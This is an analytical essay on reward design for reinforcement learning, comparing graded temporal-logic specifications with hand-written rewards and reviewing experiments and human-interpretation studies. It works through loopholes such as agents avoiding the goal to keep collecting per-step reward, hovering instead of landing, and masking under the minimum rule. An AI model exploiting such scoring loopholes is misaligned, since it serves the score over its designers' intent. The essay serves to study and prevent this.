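For each of 12 standard tasks, Adalat and Belardinelli defined "task completion", a number from 0 to 1, so that they wouldn't score one kind of reward by the other's measure. They computed it at the end of every episode and never gave it to the agent. They trained agents on three rewards: a hand-written one, usually the one that comes with the task; a formula that is only true or false; and a graded version of the formula. They used one learning algorithm for the six tasks with continuous measurements, with 10 training runs per reward, and another for the six small grid worlds, with 500 runs per reward.

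The table gives average task completion in percent. Its last column shows whether the atoms in the "graded" version really had degrees.

| Task | Hand-written reward | True-or-false formula | Graded formula | Atoms in the graded version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 | degrees |
| Cartpole | 44.7 | 30.9 | 33.3 | degrees |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 | degrees |
| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 | degrees |
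| Bipedal Walker | 16.8 | 7.4 | 14.4 | degrees |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5 | 43.4 | 45.6 | degrees |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 | degrees |
| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 | degrees |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 | true or false |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3 | 84.4 | 85.0 | true or false |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 | true or false |
| Island Navigation | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 | true or false |

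The hand-written reward beat the graded formula in nine of the 12 tasks. The graded formula led in Mountain Car and Sokoban, and its lead of 0.1 points in Frozen Lake is within the margin of error. Adalat and Belardinelli's main claim is about how the graded formula compares with the true-or-false one, which it beat in 11 tasks. The gap was largest in Acrobot, where an agent has to swing a two-part pendulum up to a target height and a true-or-false verdict gives it almost nothing to learn from.

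The count of nine overstates the case against grading. In four tasks, Adalat and Belardinelli used true-or-false atoms in the graded version too, because distances on a small grid tend to lead the agent towards obstacles. In the other eight tasks, the hand-written reward scores higher in six, and its median advantage across all eight is about 3 points. A gap of that size can arise without grading. In Frozen Lake, the two formula columns differ by 3.2 points even though Adalat and Belardinelli list the same formulas and atoms for both.

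Some of the hand-written rewards also use extra signals from the simulator. Adalat and Belardinelli built their formulas only from what the agent itself observes and does, and the formulas might have done better with those extra signals.

The hidden measure, on the other hand, is often biased towards the formula, because it averages atoms taken from the specification itself. These are "balanced" and "at the goal position" in Cartpole (the position atom, as printed, keeps rising beyond the goal), "upright" and "stabilised" in Pendulum, and "upright" and "smooth" in Bipedal Walker. An agent trained on those atoms should have an advantage when scored on them, but the hand-written reward still led in all three tasks.

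Mountain Car, one of the two real wins for grading, has a similar flaw. The hidden measure is again an atom of the specification, this time the car's progress from x = −1.2 on the left to the flag at x = 0.5. The car starts near x = −0.5, in the valley between two hills, so a car that never moved would score about 41%. Agents trained on each of the three rewards averaged between 37% and 42%, which suggests that few episodes ended at the flag under any of them.

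Task completion is also averaged over all of training, including the early episodes when the agent acts largely at random. An agent that learns slowly but ends well can therefore get the same figure as one that learns quickly but ends badly. This makes the largest gap among the truly graded tasks, in Conveyor Belt, hard to interpret. The agent has four or five steps to push a vase off a moving belt before the vase breaks, and the graded formula adds credit for being close to the vase. The resulting 28.7% could mean that agents learned the rescue late, or that they ended up just standing next to the vase. Distinguishing these would require each agent's own score alongside its task completion.

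Island Navigation is a weak test of grading, but its formulas show how a formal specification can reward the wrong behaviour. The agent has to walk to a goal without stepping into water. As printed, the specification gives 100 for "always out of the water", 50 for "eventually at the goal" and −1 for time, and the software gives these amounts again at every step for as long as each formula holds. In the original version of this task, reaching the goal ends the episode. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9, an agent that reaches the goal at step 10 collects about

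99 · (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹) + 50 · 0.9⁹ ≈ 664

while an agent that stays on dry land and never goes to the goal collects about 99 / (1 − 0.9) = 990. A well-trained agent therefore has a reason to avoid the goal. The measured 76.7%, which includes partial credit for ending near the goal, would fit such behaviour but does not prove it. The agent's return settled after 144 episodes on average, compared with 1,302 for the hand-written reward, so the reward on which training settled sooner produced the worse agent.

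Sokoban is the task closest to the dispute about gaming. The agent has to reach a goal, but a box is in the way, and if the agent pushes it into a corner, the box can't be moved out again. The reward DeepMind originally supplied with this task doesn't penalize that damage, to test whether agents cause it. Adalat and Belardinelli included it in their specification as an atom that is 1 for a box in a corner and 0.5 for a box against a single wall. Task completion rose from 50.2% with the hand-written reward to 52.0% with the true-or-false formula and 53.2% with the graded one. The true-or-false formula therefore achieved more than half of the improvement, and a designer could have added the same penalty to the hand-written reward.

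Sokoban, Conveyor Belt and Island Navigation come from a set of safety tasks that DeepMind published in 2017. The set also includes reward gaming tasks, in which the supplied reward has a known loophole and a hidden measure records whether the agent uses it. Adalat and Belardinelli chose tasks about side effects and safe exploration instead.

### Drones, keys and doors

Fuzzy rules did slightly better than a conventional reward in one recent comparison, but only when the task was hard. In *Fuzzy Logic Theory-based Adaptive Reward Shaping for Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARS)*, Şahin, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated racing drones to fly through a zigzag of gates and then hover at an end point. Their conventional reward has five terms: a bonus for each gate, a reward for hovering at the end, a term for reducing the distance to the next gate, a term for lining up with its centre,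 and a penalty for crashing. The fuzzy version changes only the distance term. Its rules give a high reward for flying fast when the gate is far and slowly when it is near, and membership functions grade "fast", "slow", "far" and "near".

Şahin and colleagues trained each version from five random seeds and flew every trained policy 5,000 times. They also tried two standard methods of turning fuzzy rules into a number, Mamdani and Sugeno. The drone is 32.5 centimetres wide. The easy course has six gates, each 60 centimetres across. The hard course has eight gates, each 45 centimetres across, at varying heights and turned by up to 60 degrees.

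| Course | Success at the last gate | Difference between rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | above 95% on average | almost none |
| Medium | above 90% | conventional reward slightly ahead |
| Hard | above 90% for the Mamdani version | Mamdani highest on average and steadiest across seeds |

On the hard course, the conventional reward reached 95% with some seeds but did much worse with others. With that reward, gate-passing leveled off after about 150 rounds of training, compared with about 100 for the fuzzy versions. Şahin and colleagues report that the fuzzy versions improved the success rate by up to about 5%.

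Success rate is a fairer measure than a margin, because both versions contain the same bonus for passing a gate and neither one's special term enters the success rate. But the fuzzy term uses the drone's speed, while the term it replaces does not. A hand-written term that rewarded slowing down near a gate might have helped just as much. Without testing one, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the fuzzy rules and how much from the extra information.

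The conventional term is harder for a drone to game than the fuzzy one. It rewards the change in distance from one step to the next, so a drone gains nothing by approaching a gate, retreating and approaching again. The fuzzy term gives its full value at every step, so a drone could in principle collect it by moving slowly around in front of a gate without flying through. The high success rates show that the trained drones rarely did this, probably because passing gates earned more.

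Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, found a much larger advantage for a formal method. An agent in a grid world had to pick up a key and then open a door. The hand-written reward, supplied with the task, gives nothing until the door opens and then between 0.1 and 1, depending on how quickly the agent opened it. The formal method used a reward machine, a small automaton that moves from one stage of the task to the next when a temporal-logic formula becomes true and gives a reward each time it changes stage. The researchers trained five agents on each reward for every grid size from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12.

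They report average rewards and episode lengths, and these figures fit only one pattern of successes among the five agents:

| Grid size | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful agents, hand-written reward | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Successful agents, reward machine | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The averages are in units of the supplied hand-written reward, and the reward machine scored higher even on that measure. However, its advantage came from rewarding the agent for the key as well as the door and letting it observe which stage it had reached, not from grading. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues chose the reward amounts by hand rather than computing them as margins. A designer could write two lines of code to give the same bonus for picking up the key, though the automaton keeps track of the stages more reliably in longer tasks.

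The same paper contains a failure that resembles gaming. A cart had to balance a pole while moving first to region A on the left and then to region B on the right. It earned 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. Some trained carts went to A and stayed on that side, collecting 2 per step for a total return of about 800. A cart that completed the task earned about 3,000, so these carts were stuck at a local optimum, a policy that small changes do not improve, rather than exploiting the score. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues wrote a formula that became true when a cart lingered on the left for 300 steps, and they ended the episode whenever that happened. After that, all 10 training runs succeeded. The formula made the repair short and readable, but they could write it only because they knew what the failure looked like.

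### What the experiments leave out

All of these studies measure how quickly an agent learns and how well it performs after a fixed amount of training. Exploitability instead concerns what happens to the intended goal as optimization pressure rises. A score that is hard to learn from may look safe only because no agent has yet learned enough to find its loopholes. An agent can also do badly on an easily learned score for reasons unrelated to gaming.

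Singh and Saha came closest to varying the optimization pressure. They doubled the training of HalfCheetah, a running robot, from one million steps to two million. The robot ran faster and its benchmark reward reached a record of more than 13,000, but its results became erratic because its front leg sometimes hit its back leg at that speed. The training formula measured forward speed, and the benchmark reward and distance covered measured roughly the same thing, so they were unlikely to reveal a gap between the training score and the goal.

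None of these studies increases the optimization pressure step by step on both kinds of score while independently measuring whether the goal is met. The robot arm task would suit such a test. The goal could be to keep the tip at the target and the whole arm, including the elbow, clear of the obstacles. A separate program would check this in every run without showing the agent the result. Several designers would each write a weighted sum and a formula from the same task description, with access to the same sensors, so that the outcome did not depend on how well one person happened to choose weights or atoms.

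The experimenters would then train agents on every score for, say, one, ten and a hundred times the usual number of steps. They could also add pressure without more training by producing many policies and keeping the highest-scoring one. At each level of pressure, they would record the score and the share of runs that meet the intended goal. If the score keeps rising while that share falls, the agents are gaming the score. Because the scores have different scales, the experimenters would have to compare them at equal amounts of training or equal numbers of policies to choose from.

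Comparing one formula with one weighted sum is not enough, since the two typically differ in several respects. A better design would separately vary whether the requirements are combined by a sum or a minimum and whether the measurements are capped. It would also include some minimum-based scores generated from a formal language and others written directly by a designer. If these two kinds of minimum-based score failed at the same level of optimization pressure, the protection would come from the minimum rather than the formal language.

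Both original scores leave out the elbow. If some designers included it and others forgot it, the experiment would also show whether writing a formula makes people less likely to leave out a requirement. Training on a single pair of scores cannot test this, because it is a claim about designers.

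## Can people check that a graded specification says what they mean?

When a designer forgets to account for the arm's elbow, a formula is better than a weighted sum only if it makes the omission easier to spot. Researchers who call temporal logic interpretable have rarely tested whether people can spot such omissions. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable. Three of them cited research on human understanding, and none had anyone other than its authors try to interpret the formulas.

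### Reading someone else's formula

Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 adults, mostly volunteers from the general public, plus some recruited from formal-methods research groups. Each participant judged 30 cases. A case showed the starting position in a grid-based game of capture the flag and a signal temporal logic specification that restricted the blue team's movements. To win, blue had to reach the flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Participants chose between three answers: every plan that satisfies the specification wins, no plan can satisfy it, or some plan satisfies it and still loses, which means the specification has a loophole.

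The participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped after finding one winning plan instead of considering every plan.

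Training in formal methods helped only slightly. Scores rose with self-rated familiarity, but the correlation was 0.28, and the 13 most familiar participants were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English but were not measurably better at judging it, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Siu and colleagues conclude that temporal-logic specifications are not inherently interpretable, and ask their field to stop claiming broadly that they are.

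A designer who checks their own formula has the advantage of having written it, and probably has more practice than the participants. But real tasks are harder than this game, which had motionless opponents, an exact definition of winning and formulas of at most 49 symbols. The participants also didn't have to consider how well a plan satisfied the specification. To predict what an agent will do with a graded specification, a reader must work out which satisfying behaviour scores highest.

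Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to get people to think harder in a follow-up study, *STL*. Each of the 55 participants judged whether ten specifications were valid. One group had to draw three winning paths before approving a specification, or one losing path before rejecting it. A second group did the same while software rejected any path that broke the specification, and a third drew nothing. Accuracy was 66% and 67% in the first two groups and 62% in the third, which is not a significant difference. Without the software's feedback, 34% of the drawn paths violated the specification they were supposed to illustrate. One participant used a better method, imagining a robot that wanted to get caught and asking whether the specification would stop it.

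### Writing goals and writing rewards

Neither experiment included a reward function, so neither shows that formulas are harder to read than rewards. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared goals and rewards as ways of stating a task, and most of its participants had never taken an AI course. The tasks involved a robot carrying a suitcase, a set of blocks to stack, and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. Participants watched a video of the desired behaviour, then specified it both as a goal, by ticking the facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward, by filling in a table of points for taking particular actions while particular facts held. A separate group saw finished specifications and picked the matching video out of three.

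| Task | People | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify, main study | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Specify, with videos that mark when facts become false | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Specify, suitcase task only, points for facts without actions | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Predict the behaviour | 15 | 93% | 91% |

Participants therefore did much better with rewards in the main study and about equally well with both in the small follow-ups. They still preferred goals, so how easy a specification feels to write is a poor guide to whether it is right. In the main study, 87% of participants found goals easier to specify, and they took an average of 82 seconds to specify a goal and 149 to specify a reward.

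The most common mistake with goals was to include a condition that was true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot puts it down at the end. That makes the goal impossible to reach. Temporal logic could express what these people meant, as "eventually holding the suitcase, and eventually always suitcase in the right room". But they would have to use the kind of operators that Siu and colleagues' participants struggled to interpret.

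In the studies by Rani and colleagues, people more often overspecified, adding details that the task did not need, than underspecified, leaving open behaviours they did not want. The researchers had expected more underspecification, which is the fault that allows gaming. In the main study, 36% of all rewards and 13% of all goals were correct but overspecified. Another 9% of the rewards produced the right behaviour but allowed others that scored equally well; incomplete goals counted as wrong. In both follow-ups, every correct answer was overspecified. These results are only weak evidence that people rarely leave things out, because each task had six or seven facts and participants could see all of them on the screen, so they did not have to remember any.

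Experts also make mistakes when they write rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write a reward for an agent that should spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners of a small grid. Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. For 53% of them, the best policy under their reward failed to do the task properly in at least one layout of the grid.

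One participant set the reward at 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. These rewards rank the situations in an order that looks sensible, but the best policy under them is to stay at the water and drink forever. The agent earns 0.3 for each step there without thirst, while walking to the food risks steps at −1. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the experts ranked situations in this way and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Of the 22 experts whose discarded rewards could be compared with the one they submitted, 15 had discarded a reward that worked better with at least one standard algorithm.

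A reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the experts added guidance. This supports Jothimurugan and colleagues' complaint that people use rewards both to state a task and to steer the learner. It does not show that a formula would have been better, since "always not hungry" fails at the first hungry step and "eventually not hungry" is satisfied by a single meal.

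### A precise formula with the wrong meaning

A score is unambiguous if fixed rules give every behaviour exactly one value. A person understands the score if they can tell which behaviours will get a high value. Formulas are unambiguous, but so is the hand-written reward for the arm once the designer has set c₁ and c₂. Whether people understand either one depends on those people, so it can't be determined from the notation alone.

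Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, give an example of a precise formula with the wrong meaning. The requirement was that whenever a vehicle reaches a parking zone, its parking planner must become active within 2 seconds. A small language model translated this as

always, during the first 2 seconds: (if in the parking zone, then planner active)

The 2 seconds in the formula run from the start of the trip instead of from the vehicle's arrival in the parking zone. A hurried reader could easily approve the formula anyway, because its atoms and number are correct. A vehicle that arrives after 3 seconds satisfies it without ever activating the planner, so an agent could exploit it just by arriving late. The correct formula is "always (if in the parking zone, then eventually, within 2 seconds, planner active)".

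### Can software do the checking?

Supporters of formal specifications can reply that explicit semantics help machines even if they don't help readers. A program can simulate an agent, compute the margin of every clause, and flag clauses that never affected the result. It can also search for runs that violate the formula, without stopping once it has found one good plan.

A loophole, however, is a run that satisfies the formula but fails the intended goal, so a violation of the formula is not a loophole. Software could find loopholes in capture the flag because "blue wins" has an exact definition, which lets the program search for a plan that satisfies the specification and loses. Designers usually have no such definition of their goal, and if they had one, they could put it in the formula. Without one, the software can still choose runs for a person to judge.

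Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people runs that satisfy the formula by only a small margin, since these may be borderline cases. This could reveal a limit that is slightly too loose, but probably not a missing requirement. For example, if the formula doesn't require the arm's elbow to stay clear of obstacles, a run with the elbow inside an obstacle can still have the highest possible margin.

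Two tools let people check examples instead of formulas. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes *STL Debugger*, which generates example signals for a formula so that its writer can compare them with what they meant. The researchers found it useful for their own traffic formulas, even with their background in logic, but did not test it on anyone else. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a person labels example runs and answers questions in plain language, and the software works out the formula. The researchers leave a study with human users to future work.

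Similar help exists for hand-written rewards. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments in which a reward leads to bad behaviour. In one case, a simulated self-driving car crashed on an almost empty road with two other cars. The search helped recover better rewards, although the designers in the experiment were also simulated. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how well a reward's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's preferences. Formulas still have one advantage, because a program can report which clause failed and by how much.

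### Specifications drafted by AI models

Language models can now draft specifications, leaving people to check them. In Ye and Yin's method, a model translates a written requirement into a signal temporal logic formula, and software translates the formula back into English. The user accepts or corrects the English version without ever seeing the formula. For the parking planner, the English began "Throughout the first 2 seconds", which made the mistake much easier to notice.

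With this loop, the best models went from about 89% correct on the first attempt to 99.2% accepted within ten rounds. A panel of three language models acted as the user in that experiment. Experts checked 634 formulas that the panel had accepted and found 629 correct. Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with real people, who accepted a formula in 202 of them, but this figure includes any incorrect formulas that people accepted.

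That gap is serious because Siu and colleagues' participants tended to wrongly approve specifications. Comparing an English sentence with one's own intention is probably easier than predicting every possible game, but Ye and Yin show what happens if people do it badly. When they made the automatic check wrongly approve formulas at a rate of 10%, the share of accepted formulas for one mid-sized model rose to 92%, while the share of correct ones fell from 76% to 62.5%. The strongest model lost only about 2 points because it produced fewer wrong formulas to begin with.

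In *claimcheck*, Amster (2026) replaces the user with a second model, which compares the back-translation with the original requirement. This works only if the requirement is complete. Careful reading by an expert can find errors in a specification that a proof misses. For *AuXSpec* (2026), a researcher compared 300 program specifications with their descriptions, without AI help. This review alone caught nine of the 14 specifications with errors. A computer had already proved that each of the nine agreed with its executable version, because both versions contained the same mistake.

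Some evidence suggests that drafting tools help people write specifications. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students wrote specifications for short programs, succeeding in 42.1% of tasks by hand and 85.7% with a language-model tool. However, the researchers gave them tests that passed only if the specification was correct, and a designer with a new task has no such tests. For *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 students with relevant training rated model-written specifications as easy to understand, but nobody tested whether the students had understood them.

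A clause drafted by a vision model can be readable and still contain a bad number. In *Video2STL*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) had a model turn videos of a task into formulas without numerical limits. They set the limits using successful robot runs, then kept only formulas that about 90% of a second set of successful runs satisfied. Across four tasks, robots trained with these formulas succeeded at some point during 85.8% of episodes, compared with 81.5% for robots trained with the benchmark's hand-written rewards.

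One task was to stand a peg upright, and the formula also required the robot to let go of it, although the benchmark did not. The fitted limit counted the peg as "Upright" up to a tilt of 15.9 degrees, but the peg falls over beyond 11.8. The robot often let go too soon, and the peg was standing at the end of only 5% of episodes. A reader would have to know the peg's tipping angle to object to the clause. The filter could not catch the error either, because it only checked that successful runs satisfied the formula, and they all pass when a limit is too loose. Atasever and colleagues would have needed to include failed runs to catch it, such as one in which the robot releases the peg at 14 degrees.

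## Do the rules for combining clauses open new loopholes?

A designer can write the right formula and still get a faulty score. The sign of the score shows whether a run satisfies the formula, but the scoring rules also rank satisfying runs against each other, and do the same for violating runs. Training pushes an agent up that ranking, so a strange ranking can mislead the agent even when every score has the correct sign.

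### Progress that earns nothing

The minimum rule stops success on one clause from making up for failure on another, but progress on any clause except the worst doesn't raise the score. Suppose the arm's goal margin is −0.6 and its obstacle margin is −0.1, so its score is −0.6. If the arm learns to keep clear of the obstacles and raises the obstacle margin to 0.1, its score is still −0.6. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this shadowing, and it is also known as masking. An agent that learns by trying small changes can't tell this useful change from a useless one.

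Li and colleagues see the same property as a strength because only the bottleneck counts at any moment, so the agent works on whatever is holding the task back. This is reasonable as long as the agent can still improve the bottleneck, but with an "always" clause it sometimes can't.

Suppose the tip of the arm cuts 0.1 into an obstacle at step 5 of 200. The obstacle clause is now −0.1, and nothing the arm does later can raise it or the overall score above that. The arm can finish 0.3 from the goal, with a goal margin of −0.1, and score the same as if it had reached the goal. It can also cut 0.1 into the other obstacle any number of times without lowering the score. None of this raises the score, so the arm isn't exploiting it, but the score no longer penalizes these failures.

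The safety penalty in Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's reward fixes this problem because each further violation also lowers the reward. In one of their tasks, a simulated point had to reach a target while avoiding hazards. Their full method satisfied the specification in 64% of test runs on average, while the version without the penalty never satisfied it. In a similar grid task, the penalty made no difference because a collision ended the run before the penalty could apply.

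### Metres against degrees

The minimum rule compares margins without their units, so the choice of units affects which clause has the smallest margin. Suppose an arm carrying a cup must end within 0.2 metres of its goal and tilt the cup by less than 10 degrees. The table compares two runs that both satisfy the formula.

| Run | Final distance | Tilt | Score with distance in metres | Score with distance in centimetres |
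|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 m | 9.5° | min(0.05, 0.5) = 0.05 | min(5, 0.5) = 0.5 |
| B | 0.19 m | 2° | min(0.01, 8) = 0.01 | min(1, 8) = 1 |

Run A scores higher in metres, and run B scores higher in centimetres. Changing the units multiplies a margin by a positive number, which never changes its sign, so it cannot make a false formula look true. But the units do determine which satisfying run the agent prefers, and which clause it tries to satisfy while it is still failing. An arm that is 0.3 metres too far away and tilts the cup 5 degrees too much has margins of −0.3 and −5. It has to bring the tilt to within 0.3 degrees of the limit before moving closer to the goal raises its score.

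Li and colleagues warn of this effect, and rescaled the gripper's margins by hand in the toaster task because of it. Varnai and Dimarogonas list "scale-invariance" among the properties a good rule should have, meaning that multiplying every margin by the same factor multiplies the score by that factor. The minimum has this property, but it doesn't cover a change from metres to centimetres, which multiplies only one of the two margins.

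Degrees from 0 to 1 have no units, but the designer makes the same choice when drawing the membership functions. If the designer divides each margin by its limit, as in "balanced", both runs get exactly 0.05. If the designer instead counts any tilt below 5° as perfectly level, with the score falling linearly to 0 at 10°, run A gets 0.10 and run B still gets 0.05.

Atasever and colleagues set the scales from data. They divide each formula's margin by its typical size in successful robot runs, then squeeze the result into the range from −1 to 1. This replaces a designer's guess with a measurement, but the measurement depends on which runs they collected and what they count as typical.

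### Softer versions of "and"

Replacing the minimum with something closer to an average prevents masking, because every clause then contributes to the score. But Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no rule for "and" can have all three of these desirable properties: the score has the correct sign, two clauses with equal margins get that margin as their joint score, and the rule is smooth, without jumps or corners.

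In the proof, A(x, y) is the joint score of two clauses with margins x and y. When x is 0 and y is positive, the score must be 0, because it has to change sign exactly when x does. So raising y from 0 while x stays at 0 leaves the score at 0, and so does raising x while y stays at 0. A smooth function that is flat in both of these directions at a point is flat in every direction there, so for a tiny positive ε, A(ε, ε) must be negligible compared with ε. This contradicts the requirement that two clauses with equal margins of ε score ε.

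Varnai and Dimarogonas therefore allow corners where several clauses tie for the lowest margin. Their rule is a weighted average that gives the most weight to the worst clause, and its sign is always correct. But it has a fault that appears when one clause is stuck at −1 and the other improves. The figures use the setting from their experiments.

| Margin of the other clause | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
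|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score under the minimum | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Score under their rule | −1.00 | −0.93 | −0.97 | −1.00 |

When an agent can't improve one clause, getting halfway to satisfying the other earns some credit, but satisfying it comfortably loses nearly all of that credit. The agent therefore scores higher by violating the other clause than by satisfying it, which is a small but real exploit. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that under any rule with their full list of desirable properties, the score must sometimes fall as a clause comes closer to being satisfied or is satisfied by a wider margin.

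They compare their rule with an older one, the arithmetic-geometric mean. When every clause holds, it adds 1 to each margin, takes the geometric mean of the results and subtracts 1. A large margin on one clause can then make up for a small margin on another. Suppose both of the arm's obstacles lie on the far side of the goal, so that backing away from the goal gives more clearance:

| Position of the tip | Goal margin | Margin for each obstacle | Score, three clauses in one list | Score, obstacle clauses combined first |
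|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the goal | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.330 | 0.296 |
| 0.18 from the goal | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.348 | 0.257 |

The arm scores higher at the very edge of the goal region than at the goal when all three clauses are in one list, but higher at the goal when the two obstacle clauses are combined first. The two formulas are logically equivalent, so a designer could change what the agent prefers by moving a pair of brackets. Varnai and Dimarogonas point out that any rule that prevents masking has to depend on grouping like this, unlike the minimum.

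The test of all three rules used a simulated robot that had to visit each of two nearby regions at least once every four seconds. One apparent solution required the robot to move faster than it could. In some trials, a controller steered the robot towards a feasible schedule. The table gives the share of 25 training runs that found a feasible solution.

| Help from the controller | Minimum | Arithmetic-geometric mean | Varnai and Dimarogonas's rule |
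|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 48% | 60% |
| Weak | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Strong | 100% | 92% | 100% |

When their rule succeeded, it satisfied the formula 20 to 25% sooner than the minimum did. Softening the minimum therefore sped up learning, but made it less reliable without help from the controller. They suspect the arithmetic-geometric mean did badly because it rewards large improvements in a single clause too much.

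Atasever and colleagues also soften the minimum. A plain weighted average can give a false formula a positive score. For example, with a common weighting, margins of −0.1 and 0.5 average to about 0.11. Their version averages only the negative margins whenever there are any, so this example scores −0.1. However, they then take an ordinary average across separate formulas. If six of a task's seven formulas score 0.6 and the other scores −0.5, the average is 0.44. Each formula's score has the correct sign, but high scores on some formulas can still offset a violation of another.

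### Paying during the run

A margin computed at the end of a run gives the agent only one number for hundreds of actions. Many designers therefore use the formula to compute a reward at every step. Two common choices for this reward are the current degree of satisfaction and the change in it since the previous step.

Rewarding an agent at every step for the current degree lets it get more total reward by half satisfying the formula early than by fully satisfying it later. Suppose a run lasts 20 steps, the formula is "eventually near the goal", and the reward at each step is the highest degree so far. Agent A reaches a degree of 0.6 at step 2 and stops there, so it collects 19 × 0.6 = 11.4. Agent B goes around an obstacle and reaches a degree of 1 at step 12, so it collects 9 × 1 = 9. A gets more reward even though B satisfies the formula to a higher degree. If the run lasted 40 steps, B would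 get more reward, so whether the exploit works depends on the length of the run, which isn't part of the formula.

Adalat and Belardinelli reward the current degree in this way. In Island Navigation, these rewards gave the agent a reason to avoid the goal, and their graded specification for Lunar Lander has a similar problem. As printed, it gives up to 50 for being near the landing pad, up to 50 for a "soft landing" and −1 for time, all at every step. The "soft landing" atom measures whether the craft is near the pad, upright and not rotating, but not whether its legs touch the ground. A craft that hovers just above the pad can collect about 98 points per step. In the standard version of the task, the episode ends once the craft comes to rest, so landing stops the rewards. We cannot tell from the published averages whether any agent learned to hover. The true-or-false version of the specification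 does include a formula for leg contact, so the designers knew about this requirement and lost it when they rewrote the specification with degrees.

Their safety veto is also weaker than it looks, because it stops later rewards but doesn't take back earlier ones. An agent that earns 6 points per step and breaks a safety rule at step 96 of 100 keeps 570 of a possible 600 points, unless the designer has set a large penalty for the remaining steps. The agent gains nothing by breaking the rule, but the later it does so, the less it loses.

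Rewarding changes avoids this kind of accumulation. Agent A would get 0.6 in total and agent B would get 1, because the changes add up to the final value minus the initial one. In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Lorenzo Bacchiani proves that such a reward has the same best policies as one given only at the end, but it can be much easier to learn from. On two grid tasks where an agent had to visit colours in a fixed order, the reward given at the end produced a policy that satisfied the specification in none of 28 training runs on one grid and none of 11 on the other, even with up to two million episodes. The reward for changes succeeded in all 39 runs.

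The cancellation is exact only if the payments match the learner's discount factor. Write Φ_t for the margin after t steps and γ for the discount factor. A learner that receives the plain change Φ_t − Φ_{t−1} at each of N steps, and discounts later rewards, is maximizing

γᴺ⁻¹ · Φ_N − Φ₀ + (1 − γ) · ( Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + … + γᴺ⁻² · Φ_{N−1} )

The last part rewards the current margin at every step. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner used plain changes in the margin as the reward and a learner with γ = 0.995. In a 300-step run, the limit in their hazard task, the final margin carries about 22% of the weight and the earlier margins 78%. A policy that gets a fairly good margin early can again score higher than one that gets a better margin at the end.

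The known remedy is to reward the agent with γΦ_t − Φ_{t−1} instead, which makes the intermediate terms cancel. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner tried this too, and the share of satisfied runs in the hazard task fell from 64% to zero. The agent therefore couldn't learn from the version that fits their proof exactly. Their bound on the chance of success still holds, because one can compute it from finished test runs whatever reward the agent trained on.

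Atasever and colleagues combine one-time and repeated rewards. One part of their reward credits each stage of a task only once, so it can total at most 1 over a run. The other part adds the average score of the short formulas at every step, which can reach 1 each time. With equal weights, the repeated part could total as much as 100 over a 100-step run, while completing the task would add only 1, so a designer has to choose the weights carefully.

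### Clauses that never do any work

An "if" clause is satisfied whenever its condition never occurs. Bacchiani studies this with FrozenLake, a small grid on which an agent walks to a goal and has to avoid holes. He marks one square as "act" and another as "reset", and uses the formula

eventually goal, and always not hole, and always (if act, then eventually reset)

Two routes reach the goal safely in eight moves, and both satisfy the formula and earn the same reward. One crosses the act square and later the reset square. The other satisfies the last clause only vacuously, because it never touches the act square.

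Bacchiani tests for this by making the formula stricter and checking whether the run still satisfies it. Replacing "reset" with something that is always false turns the last clause into "always not act". A run that satisfies the stricter formula never needed the reset. The route through the act square doesn't satisfy it, so that route relied on the reset to satisfy the original formula.

The vacuity score of a policy is the share of its successful runs in which the clause had no effect on whether the run succeeded. If 80 of 100 runs satisfy the formula and 60 of those never touch the act square, the score is 60/80 = 0.75. A policy that never satisfies the formula has no vacuity score because it has no successful runs. Bacchiani also computes the lowest vacuity score that any sufficiently successful policy could have. In FrozenLake this is 0, so the grid's layout doesn't force an agent to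 avoid the act square.

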